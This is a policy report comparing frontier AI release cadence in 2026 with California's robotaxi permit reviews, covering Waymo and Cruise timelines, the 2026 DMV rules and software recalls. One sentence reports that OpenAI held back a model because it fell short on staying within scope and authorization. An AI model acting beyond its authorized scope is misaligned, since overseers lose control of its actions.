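# Licensing timelines and the pace of frontier AI releases

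## Why review time and release pace collide

Under a licensing system, a company may not sell or operate a product until a public authority gives permission. Aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants are regulated this way, and some legislators, researchers and company heads now want something similar for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. But licensing can be slow. Robotaxi companies spent years getting the permits they needed to carry passengers in California, while OpenAI and Anthropic each released new models about once a month during 2026. If a regulator took years to review a model, the company would have replaced it long before the decision.

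People who want more regulation make this point as readily as people who want less. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The essay also asks for mandatory testing of models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting too, but concedes that frontier models ship on a timescale of months while an agency like the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act.

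### What a gate is for

A gate is a point that a product may not pass until someone with authority has judged the evidence. For AI, Sexton reduces that judgement to one question, "Is this model safe to release?", and a model that fails would stay off the market. Recalls, fines and lawsuits come after a product is out and somebody has complained or been harmed. A gate shifts the burden of proof to the company, which has to show that the product is acceptable before release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger from a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong, and a gate makes this a requirement.

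The review window is the time between when a reviewer receives a product and its planned release. A reviewer can have this time without the power to block the release. In the United States, for example, developers may submit their models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce. The arrangement is voluntary, so CAISI cannot block a release, and, as Sexton points out, a developer can withdraw at any time.

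No review period, however long, can establish with certainty that a model is safe. "Deeming a model safe is an assessment, not a scientific fact," as Sexton puts it. A longer review allows more tests, but someone still has to decide how many are enough.

### What the licence attaches to

A licence has to name the thing it permits, and that choice largely settles how often a company must come back for another one.

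A licence can cover a single version of a product. Regulators approve a particular drug or type of aircraft, for example, and the maker must seek approval again after a large enough change. The AI equivalent is a model-by-model licence, which covers one model and requires the developer to apply again for the next, so every qualifying release needs its own review.

A licence can name a domain of use. Robotaxi permits do this with the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive. Arguably, the software can change without a new permit as long as the car stays inside that domain. This approach works badly for a general-purpose model, which may debug a bank's code and answer a question about a rash in the same week. The closest current practice is to vary safeguards according to who is using the model. Anthropic's *Introducing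 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

A licence can also cover a company. Under a developer licence, the authority approves a company's testing and safety processes, and the company may then release several models. The authority's workload depends on how many developers there are and how often it inspects them, so a developer that doubles its output does not double the number of applications.

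Model-by-model licensing also requires regulators to define what counts as one model. They would have to decide, for example, whether Fable and Mythos are one product or two. In September 2026 OpenAI released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and followed it within the month with two cheaper models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained the pair with methods similar to Astra's. A regulator would need a rule for how much of the evidence about Astra applies to Sol and Luna, and that rule could change the number of full reviews severalfold.

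### How often developers release models

Release cadence is how often a developer releases a new or materially changed model. The table below lists the main 2026 releases from Anthropic and OpenAI. The dates up to 9 June come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records of AI models. The main sources for the second half of the year are OpenAI's dated list of releases and Anthropic's announcements, including *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026).

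| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 (5th), Sonnet 4.6 (17th) | GPT-5.3 Codex (5th) |
| March | | GPT-5.4 and 5.4 Pro (5th), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17th) |
| April | Opus 4.7 (16th) | GPT-5.5 and 5.5 Pro (23rd) |
| May | Opus 4.8 (28th) | |
| June | Fable 5 (9th), Sonnet 5 (30th) | |
| July | Opus 5 (24th) | GPT-5.6 (9th) |
| September | Opus 5.5 (22nd) | GPT-6 Astra (3rd), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22nd), GPT-6.1 Sol (29th) |
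| October | | GPT-6.1 Terra (26th) |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17th) |

The table lists ten OpenAI release dates in 285 days, an average of 32 days apart, with gaps ranging from seven to 77 days. Anthropic's nine dates average 35 days apart, but the true average is lower because the table omits Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5* notes that Anthropic renewed its entire range in 48 days, between 22 September and 9 November.

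These are releases of every size. Flagships come less often and can be delayed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because, by its own account, the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to nearly two months later. Even so, the two Astra models that OpenAI released came only 75 days apart, and it released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra between them.

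As of December 2026, the pace of frontier AI releases may be about to slow. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It is hard to tell how much this delay will affect the release calendar, since customers would not have seen that model for some time anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the announcement, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing commercial models throughout the autumn. This is a fair criticism of the training delay, but it applies less to the release pause, which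 outsiders will be able to see.

### How much of a lead a review uses up

Developers mind delays because so little time separates them from their rivals. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, gives a rough measure of how quickly new models overtake old ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, drawing on Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee, adds that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced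 GPT-4, and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

A typical lead lasts seven weeks, or 49 days. Three review lengths came up in American policy discussion during 2026: 14, 30 and 90 days. A 14-day review would take up 29% of the lead, leaving five weeks. A 30-day review would take up 61%. A 90-day review would take up 184%, so the typical rival would overtake the model 41 days before its release.

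That last figure needs several qualifications. It assumes that the review begins only when the developer would otherwise have released the model. A review that starts earlier, alongside the developer's own final tests, adds fewer days. The figure also assumes that the rival does not wait. If every developer faces the same 90 days, every release date moves back equally and the seven-week gaps stay the same. Customers get each model three months later, but developers still release in the same order. The delay also does not accumulate across models if the developer keeps building the next one during the review.

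Review delays therefore matter most when they apply to one company but not another, or to one country's developers but not another's. WPXI reports that Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, and 90 days is a quarter to a half of that. In one case, a developer has estimated its own loss from a delay. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by voluntarily holding Mythos back from February to June.

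The median stay of seven weeks in first place is best read as a measure of how fast the frontier moves, and it probably overstates how fast a developer's advantage disappears. First place on the index can turn on differences smaller than its margin of error. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March, and GPT-5.5 Pro passed it 49 days later with 161.3, but Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two (155.4 to 165.5, and 158.4 to 170.3) overlap for most of their length. OpenAI also made both models, so being overtaken was not a commercial loss. A developer can also keep earning money from a model long after it loses first place.

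### How many models would be under review at once

The other half of the collision concerns the reviewers. A standard result in queueing theory, Little's law, holds that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there:

models under review = releases per year × review time in years

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, counts 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over eight years, or about 47 a year. If all of them needed a licence and each review took 30 days, about four models would be under review on an average day. With 90-day reviews, there would be about twelve.

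Most of those releases would fall below any frontier threshold. GPT-5.4 nano, from March 2026, scores 146.5 on Epoch's index, lower than GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in October 2025. A law that covered only models setting a new record on the index would have reduced the review load to 17 models in 28 months, or about seven a year.

| Review time | Share of a seven-week lead | Models under review at 47 a year | Models under review at 7 a year |
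|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 30 days | 61% | 4 | 0.6 |
| 90 days | 184% | 12 | 2 |

Under a real threshold, the number of reviews would fall somewhere between the last two columns. Seven a year is too low because a sensible rule would also cover the many models that fall just short of the record. Twenty-six days after Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as offering "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. Anthropic said Sonnet 5 came close to the performance of Opus 4.8, which had appeared a month earlier. If the threshold is a fixed level of capability, more of the cheaper models will pass it over time, and the number of reviews will rise even when the number of releases does not. The figure of 47 may also be too low, because it averages over a period that starts in 2018. It works out at about twelve releases a year for each company, whereas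 OpenAI's column above contains fifteen models in under ten months.

Average release rates also hide bunching. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists seven models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released between 9 and 18 November. If each had gone to review 30 days before its release, the same reviewers would have had all seven at once for three weeks, from 19 October to 9 November. Little's law also assumes that reviewers keep up with submissions. If models arrive faster than staff can review them, the backlog and the wait both grow. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically even now, and wants Congress to authorise at least $100 million a year.

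### Three ways to ease the collision

There are three main proposals for reconciling licences with the release calendar. Expedited review reaches the ordinary judgement faster, through priority or extra staff, and reduces only the review time in the formula above. A provisional licence permits release on incomplete evidence, with limits on use and a duty to supply the rest later, so part of the review happens while the product is in service. Sexton's memo leans towards this approach, with time-bound, reversible decisions and staged releases in which defenders of critical infrastructure get a model first. A developer licence cuts the number of reviews, since a company whose processes have satisfied the authority can release its next model without applying again. The three can be combined. For instance, a licensed developer might still need an expedited review for any model that crosses a capability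 threshold.

The common objection is that each remedy speeds up licensing by weakening the review. A shorter deadline gives reviewers less time to find problems and presses them to approve whatever they have not finished examining. A provisional licence lets a product reach the public before all the evidence is in, and by the time the rest arrives, if it ever does, customers depend on the product and it is hard to withdraw. A developer licence means that no outsider judges the particular model people will use, and a company with excellent procedures can still produce a dangerous one. Where developers pay private auditors to do the checking, critics add, the auditors may become what Sexton calls "rubber stamps for industry". On this view, a regulator that adopted all three remedies would still issue licences but could no longer stop a release.

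## How Waymo and Cruise moved through California's permits

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, were the first companies allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Waymo began testing under state rules in 2014 and received that permission in August 2023, nearly nine years later. Applications with known dates took up about a quarter of that time. Waymo spent the rest waiting for California to write its rules and doing its own testing.

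### Two regulators and seven permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it and charge them. The DMV's authority comes from a 2012 law that required it to write rules for testing and public use. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) traces the CPUC's authority to its older job of licensing charter-party carriers, the legal category for companies that carry passengers for hire. A company must get its DMV permit before it applies to the CPUC.

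The DMV issues three permits: one for testing with a safety driver who can take over, one for testing with nobody at the wheel, and one for deployment, which means commercial use outside a testing programme. The CPUC issues four more. Its two pilot permits let a company carry members of the public for free, with or without a safety driver, and its two deployment permits let it charge.

| Permit | Agency | Waymo | Cruise |
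|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | 2014 | 2015 |
| Driverless testing | DMV | 30 October 2018 | October 2020 |
| Free rides with a safety driver | CPUC | by February 2022 | by February 2022 |
| Free driverless rides | CPUC | by August 2023 | 4 June 2021 |
| Deployment | DMV | 30 September 2021 | 30 September 2021 |
| Paid rides with a safety driver | CPUC | 28 February 2022 | 28 February 2022 |
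| Paid driverless rides | CPUC | 10 August 2023 | 2 June 2022, expanded 10 August 2023 |

Most of the DMV dates come from California DMV (2021), which announced both deployment permits on the same day. *California Permits Waymo to Test Driverless Autonomous Cars on Its Streets* (Shoot, 2018) gives the date of Waymo's driverless testing permit, the first in the state.

The same permit could allow different services. When both companies began charging for rides with a safety driver, Cruise could operate only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Waymo could drive at up to 65 mph in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties. Neither could operate in heavy rain or heavy fog.

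Cruise was quicker to remove the driver. In June 2022 it received what the CPUC described as California's first permit for driverless passenger service beyond the pilot stage. The permit covered 30 cars on selected streets, with the same hours and speed limit. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

### Where the nine years went

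The DMV's testing rules took effect in September 2014, and its rules for driverless testing and deployment followed on 2 April 2018. For the three and a half years in between, no company could apply to run cars without a driver, however good its cars were. Paid rides took longer still. The CPUC began with free pilots in 2018 and didn't create its deployment permits until November 2020, according to a later CPUC order.

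The harm was smaller than the length of this wait suggests, because both companies spent the time testing with safety drivers, which they needed to do anyway. The best evidence that the rules held Waymo back is from 2018. F&I and Showroom's *Waymo Applies for Calif. Driverless Vehicle Testing* (2018) shows that the company had applied by 24 April, barely three weeks after the new rules took effect. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Waymo Filings Give New Details on Its Driverless Taxis*, Waymo was already running a driverless pilot in Arizona, where companies did not need permission.

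It is less clear that the missing fare rules held Waymo back. The company applied for its DMV deployment permit in January 2021, two months after the CPUC created permits for paid rides. But according to Insurance Journal (2021), it planned to start with safety drivers in the cars. It did not ask to charge for driverless rides until December 2022, two years after companies could first apply.

The time agencies spent on filed applications is easier to measure. The CPUC publishes a list of driverless applications with their dates, and most of the other dates come from press reports and agency letters.

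| Application | Agency | Filed | Decided | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless testing | DMV | by 24 April 2018 | 30 October 2018 | at least 189 |
| Waymo, deployment | DMV | 19 January 2021 | 30 September 2021 | 254 |
| Cruise, deployment | DMV | 29 March 2021 | 30 September 2021 | 185 |
| Cruise, paid rides with a safety driver | CPUC | 30 September 2021 | 28 February 2022 | 151 |
| Cruise, paid driverless rides | CPUC | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 209 |
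| Waymo, paid driverless rides | CPUC | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Cruise, expansion | CPUC | 16 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 237 |
| Waymo, expansion | CPUC | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| Waymo, expansion | CPUC | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Waymo, expansion and new vehicle | CPUC | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

Waymo's three dated applications up to August 2023 took at least 684 days in total. Its request to charge for rides with a safety driver adds at most 151 days, since Waymo could not have filed it before receiving its DMV deployment permit. Of the 107 months between September 2014 and August 2023, Waymo spent about 42 waiting for the 2018 rules and 22 to 27 with one of these applications under review. It spent most of the remaining 37 to 42 months on its own testing and preparation. This division is rough because for about two years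 of that time Waymo held a driverless testing permit but could not have applied to charge fares, and because the review total leaves out smaller applications, such as the one for free driverless rides.

Cruise tested with safety drivers for about five years and got its driverless testing permit two and a half years after the rules first allowed one. It probably spent much of that time preparing. After getting the permit, Cruise took 20 months to reach paid driverless rides, and it had at least one application pending throughout the last 14. Review took up a modest share of Waymo's nine years, but most of the time Cruise needed once it was ready to drive without a safety driver.

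Cruise's final 20 months are the better comparison for AI developers, which already have finished products to release. The median application in the table took about 194 days, roughly four times the seven weeks that a frontier model typically spends in first place on Epoch's index.

### What filled the review time

The CPUC spends much of a review gathering comments and preparing for a vote. CPUC (2022) gives the timeline for Cruise's first driverless application, which the company filed in November 2021. Protests and responses arrived in December. Staff released a draft decision in April 2022, the public commented on it in May, and the commissioners voted in June. The longest wait was about four months, between the first round of comments and the draft.

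Waymo's 2023 review was similar. The public normally has 20 days to respond to an application, but staff extended this to 49 days, partly because of the holidays and partly because San Francisco's transport agencies wanted more time. The comment period closed on 30 January 2023. Waymo replied the same day, and the vote came 192 days later.

Expansions went much faster when staff approved them by letter. According to the CPUC list, Waymo's 2024 and 2025 requests took effect this way after 42 and 54 days. Staff could also have decided Cruise's 2022 expansion request, but they referred it to the commissioners because it raised policy concerns, and it took 237 days. Waymo's 2026 request, which covered a much larger area and a new vehicle, also drew protests, and staff suspended the deadline to review it further. So similar applications can take six weeks or eight months, depending on how controversial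 they are and who decides.

Both companies could keep operating under their existing permits while they waited for the August vote. Waymo could already offer free driverless rides throughout San Francisco (CPUC, 2023). Cruise could do the same, and could also charge for driverless rides at night in parts of the city. The wait cost them revenue, but they could keep adding miles and fixing problems. A law that kept an AI model off the market until its review ended would hurt the developer more, unless it also allowed limited release during the review.

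### What the 2023 approval examined

Before the August 2023 vote, neither agency had to establish for itself that the cars drove well enough for the whole city. Under the rules in force in 2021, an applicant for a DMV deployment permit had to describe its operational design domain, show that the technology could detect and respond to road situations lawfully, and provide $5 million of insurance or a bond. The company also certified that it had run its own tests and was satisfied that its vehicles were safe. The DMV could reject an application, but it relied heavily on the applicant's word about safety.

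The CPUC left the assessment of driving to the DMV. *Resolution TL-19144* (CPUC, 2023) describes how CPUC staff checked that Waymo's application was complete and that its Passenger Safety Plan was reasonable. The plan covers matters such as how passengers identify the right car, how they contact the company during a ride, and what the company does if somebody hostile approaches the vehicle. These checks are sensible, but they don't measure how well the car drives.

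San Francisco's transport agencies and its disability office objected to both applications for reasons more related to driving. In their protest against Cruise, which the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) summarises, they counted 92 unplanned stops reported in 911 calls between 29 May and 31 December 2022, most of them involving Cruise cars. The city also said Cruise cars had obstructed a fire engine, run over a fire hose and entered an emergency scene. It asked the CPUC to create measures of driverless readiness, limit fleet growth, and keep the cars out of downtown and off the roads at peak hours.

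In a separate filing, SFMTA, the city's transport agency, pointed out that the same software drove every Cruise car. If 200 cars would all make the same mistake, it is better to think of one violation as 200. This also applies to AI models, which can have millions of users at once.

CPUC staff decided that San Francisco's arguments were not proper grounds for a protest, because CPUC procedures do not allow protests that reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy objections. Cruise argued that its cars' technical performance was the DMV's responsibility and that traffic violations were the city's. The objections therefore had no obvious place in the CPUC's review, although staff acknowledged them and the CPUC promised to address them in later rules.

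The CPUC approved both applications even though it also lacked the evidence to compare the two companies. San Francisco accepted that most of the incidents it had documented did not involve Waymo, but it could not tell whether Waymo drove better or just less. Commissioner John Reynolds said on the day of the vote that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" against human drivers, though he believed the technology could make roads safer.

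### Cruise's suspension

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, 75 days after the CPUC's vote, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It said the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC later stayed its approval of the expansion and still listed the stay in February 2026, by which time General Motors had given up on robotaxis.

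Cruise had passed every tier, testing with safety drivers and then without them, and carrying passengers for free and then for money. The sequence still did some good, because it limited how many people the cars could hurt at each stage. Cruise's first paid driverless service had 30 cars, working at night on selected streets. But the last approval removed most of the remaining limits at once, when the city was already reporting problems.

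A longer review of the same documents would probably not have prevented the accident. The car behaved badly after an unusual collision, a fault that a reviewer might have found by asking the right question or running the right simulation. Cruise also failed in what it told the regulator afterwards, which no test before approval could have measured. San Francisco's proposed limits would have exposed fewer cars to such situations but would not have fixed either fault. The DMV protected the public by using its power to suspend a permit, which depended on the agency learning what had happened.

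### Waymo's record since 2023

Waymo went through the same permits and kept growing. Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Scales Toward 1 Million Weekly Rides After California Approval For Expansion* (2026) reports that the company provides 500,000 paid rides a week nationally and has completed more than 20 million trips in total. In August 2026 the CPUC allowed it to expand across 18 California counties, including San Diego and Sacramento. Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026) reports that the DMV had approved the same areas a year earlier. The two agencies' reviews therefore ran largely one after the other.

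In the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026), Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp gives the company's latest safety estimate, that its vehicles have 94% fewer collisions that cause serious injuries, presumably compared with human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's cars have driven more than 220 million miles without a driver, enough for a meaningful comparison. But the result depends on which human drivers and roads the company chose for the baseline, and outsiders should be able to check both.

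Robotaxis with a low rate of serious injuries can still block first responders, the problem that San Francisco raised in 2023. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) describes several Waymo cars that got stuck in San Francisco's streets during a power cut in December 2025, and another that blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin, Texas. In July 2026 the federal road safety regulator found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. California has since passed a law that lets it penalise companies whose cars block responders for more than 30 minutes, but the law does not take effect until July 2028.

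On 17 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It objected to "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people were working (Land Line, *California to Waymo*, 2026). Waymo linked the order to encounters on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, but its cars can still use surface streets.

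Land Line, which covers the trucking industry, also reports that Waymo vehicles had been in 536 of the 572 crashes involving automated vehicles that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November. This count is little evidence about safety, because Waymo has by far the largest robotaxi service and would have most of the crashes even if its cars were safer than everyone else's. The count also does not adjust for miles driven or show who was at fault. The construction zone incidents are better evidence against the company, because the same error kept happening.

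Waymo's record is much better than Cruise's, but there was little sign of the difference in their permits, since both companies held the same approvals on 10 August 2023. The freeway ban suggests that permission to drive somewhere is a poor guarantee of safe driving there, even for Waymo, and that a regulator needs to keep monitoring companies after approving them.

### The 2026 rules

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Waymo and Cruise had broadly followed this order before it was required. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each of the two phases, and heavy vehicles 500,000.

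For a large company, the mileage requirement adds weeks at most. Thirty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 17 days. Cruise would have passed easily. Electrek (2021) reports that in its deployment application, Cruise claimed 2 million autonomous miles in San Francisco alone, while Waymo claimed 83,000 in the area and many more elsewhere.

Driving 50,000 miles also reveals little about rare accidents. If a car completes *n* miles without a particular kind of accident, we can be 95% confident that the rate of such accidents is below about 3/*n* per mile. For 50,000 miles, that is roughly one accident every 17,000 miles. A car that seriously injured somebody that often would be far too dangerous to deploy, but it could still complete the required miles without injuring anyone. The requirement is mainly useful for screening out companies with very little experience.

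The safety case is a bigger change. It is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. According to Covington, a law firm that advises clients on the rules, it must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV will evaluate its substance and may bring in outside technical help. In 2021 the company certified that it was satisfied with its own testing. Now the DMV must also be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accidents or injuries before it grants a deployment permit, although the rules do not define that term.

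The DMV will still see only part of the evidence. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says companies must describe how their evidence supports the safety case but need not submit all of it, because it may be highly technical and voluminous. The agency also declined to impose a single standard, since the industry has several. This flexibility is probably unavoidable while the technology is still changing, but it leaves reviewers dependent on what the company chooses to describe. They would need to ask for the underlying tests in the areas that worry them most.

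The new rules also let the DMV respond to problems after approval by limiting a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather, without suspending the whole service. The agency collects more data too, including reports of system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. San Francisco had asked for data on unplanned stops three years earlier. Some later changes to a service require a permit amendment.

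The DMV opened the first draft of these rules for comment on 25 April 2025, revised it twice, and adopted the final version a year later. The rules may not last, because the California Teamsters have promised legal action and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them, according to Covington.

The CPUC is revising its own rules separately. CPUC (2025) announced a new proceeding on 28 August 2025, which also covers partnerships with other passenger carriers and the use of privately owned automated cars. Baker's proposed decision of 4 September 2026 deals with the more administrative questions. The commissioners could vote on it no earlier than 8 October, and it would have no legal effect until they approved it.

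Several of Baker's proposals would cut delay without weakening the safety review. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, runs a purpose-built vehicle with no windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer. Under the existing rules, it had to request an exemption from inspections of equipment the vehicle doesn't have. Exemptions in the pilot programme last at most 12 months and staff can renew them only once, while the underlying carrier permits run for three years. For paid services, the commissioners must approve every exemption, though nobody has contested one so far. Baker proposes to drop the unnecessary requests, let staff decide the routine ones, and keep each exemption for as long as the facts behind it stay materially the same. The CPUC will decide separately whether robotaxis may carry children travelling alone.

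## What a robotaxi permit lets a company change by software update

Waymo received its DMV deployment permit in September 2021 and has since replaced the software that drives its cars several times. It didn't need a new permit each time, because the permit limits where, when and in which vehicles the company may operate, but not which code it runs. Waymo can change how every car in its fleet drives by sending an over-the-air update, without prior DMV approval.

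### Changes that need a new application

The California DMV's first list of changes that needed its approval took effect in April 2018. The California Code of Regulations' *Amendment of Application* (2018) required a company to submit an amended application before making any of five changes. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text of the 2026 deployment rules, keeps those five and adds two.

| Change | Needed approval from 2018 | Needs approval from 2026 |
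|---|---|---|
| Different level of automation | Yes | Yes |
| New type of road | Yes | Yes |
| Top speed raised by more than 15 mph | Yes | Yes |
| New geographic area | Yes | Yes |
| Removal of a restriction on the permit, such as one on bad weather | Yes | Yes |
| New make or model of vehicle | No | Yes |
| Different days or hours of operation | No | Yes |

SAE International, an engineering body, defines the levels of driving automation. Robotaxis are at level 4, which means they need no human driver within their operational design domain.

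The 2026 text also tightens the speed rule. Under the old wording, a company could arguably have raised its cars' top speed by 15 mph, and later by another 15, without applying. The new wording measures the increase from the speed on the approved permit. The list would still let a company approved for 30 mph go to 45 without applying, and a car at 45 mph has 2.25 times the kinetic energy it has at 30.

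An amended application costs $3,275 and must include an updated description of the safety case. For an ordinary car, the company must also complete at least 25,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain, with or without a safety driver. A large company could drive that far in days. The minimum is 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles and 250,000 for heavy trucks.

The DMV's review will usually take longer than the driving. The agency has 30 business days to tell the company whether its application is incomplete, then another 30 to point out deficiencies in a complete one. It can't approve a driverless service until 30 days after giving public notice, and the rules set no general deadline for the final decision. The company can't deploy the change while it waits. Covington warns that manufacturers may need to allow for this lead time when planning operational or technical changes.

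### Updates that change how the car drives

No item on the list covers an update that only alters driving behaviour within the approved domain. A company could replace the software that predicts where pedestrians will walk, or make its cars more assertive at junctions, and send the new version to every car without applying. Yet on a literal reading, the same company would need an amended application and 25,000 test miles to start its service an hour later each morning.

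The rules do regulate updates in other ways. A company must certify that it will update its software as needed to improve safety, and by the day any change in traffic law takes effect. It must also have a process for keeping its maps current. The California DMV says it wants companies to have established methods for developing, validating and releasing updates as conditions in the domain change. The company must prevent a customer-owned car from driving itself until the car has the latest required update. In each case, the company decides when an update is ready.

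Two other provisions might reach further, but their wording is unclear. The DMV can immediately suspend a permit if a company deploys "autonomous vehicle functions that were not disclosed" in its application. A new way of changing lanes may or may not count as a function. The DMV can also act, after giving notice, if a company fails to report changes to the information in its application within ten business days. This could require a company to report any update that makes its safety case out of date, but the provision refers to a section whose own ten-day rule covers only the company's name, contact details and remote staff. Even on the broad reading, the company would have to report the update but not wait for approval.

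The DMV expects companies to refine the safety case throughout the life of the driving system. But the deployment rules require an updated description only with an amended application, and a deployment permit has no expiry date. A company that never expanded could therefore run one version after another for years after a single review. So far this has mattered less because robotaxi companies want to grow, and the DMV can review the current software each time they add a new area or vehicle. Those reviews will become rarer once a company covers most of the state.

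### How Waymo releases an update

The main checks on an ordinary update are the company's own. Waymo's *Safety Report* (2021) describes a sequence that starts in simulation. If engineers have changed the code so that cars recognise closed construction zones more reliably, for example, they replay past encounters from the fleet's records with the new software in control, varying details such as the speed of a nearby car. The software then drives on a closed course, where staff can stage situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road. If it does well, a few cars use it on public roads before the rest of the fleet receives it.

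A good safety driver takes over before the car hits anything, so Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona, counts 47 events in which a car touched something or somebody, 18 on the road and 29 only in simulation. Much of the evidence therefore depends on how realistically the simulator models other road users. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, a new software version will look safer than it is.

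The company then decides whether to release the software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), a paper by Waymo's safety staff, describes this decision as a judgement about the risk that remains in each candidate version. Reviewers consider factors such as the predicted collision rate, how the software responds when another road user creates a danger, and cybersecurity.

This review can block a release, but Waymo itself makes the decision. Its engineers can examine far more evidence than the DMV could and understand it better, but they work for the company that loses money when a release is late. Outsiders cannot see how many candidate releases fail the review or how close the successful ones came to failing.

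### Recalls carried out by software

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, within five working days and fix it free of charge. A robotaxi company usually carries out a recall by sending out new software, sometimes before it files the report, and rarely has to take cars to a garage.

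Four Waymo recalls between May 2025 and June 2026 show how the timing varies.

| Fault | Date of report | Vehicles | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | In the release of 7 November 2024 |
| Driving on before a school bus had turned off its lights or folded its stop arm | 10 December 2025 | More than 3,000 | Already in every affected car |
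| Slowing and then driving into standing water on faster roads | 1 May 2026 | 3,791 | Still in development |
| Entering closed freeway construction zones and continuing at speed | 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Began on 16 June 2026 |

In the first case, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software from before the November 2024 release. Waymo filed it 186 days after that release, so the recall made the fault public but did not fix it. In the school bus recall, too, every affected car had already received the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). But the update may not have been enough, since Austin's school district complained that Waymo cars kept illegally passing its buses after the company said it had updated the cars.

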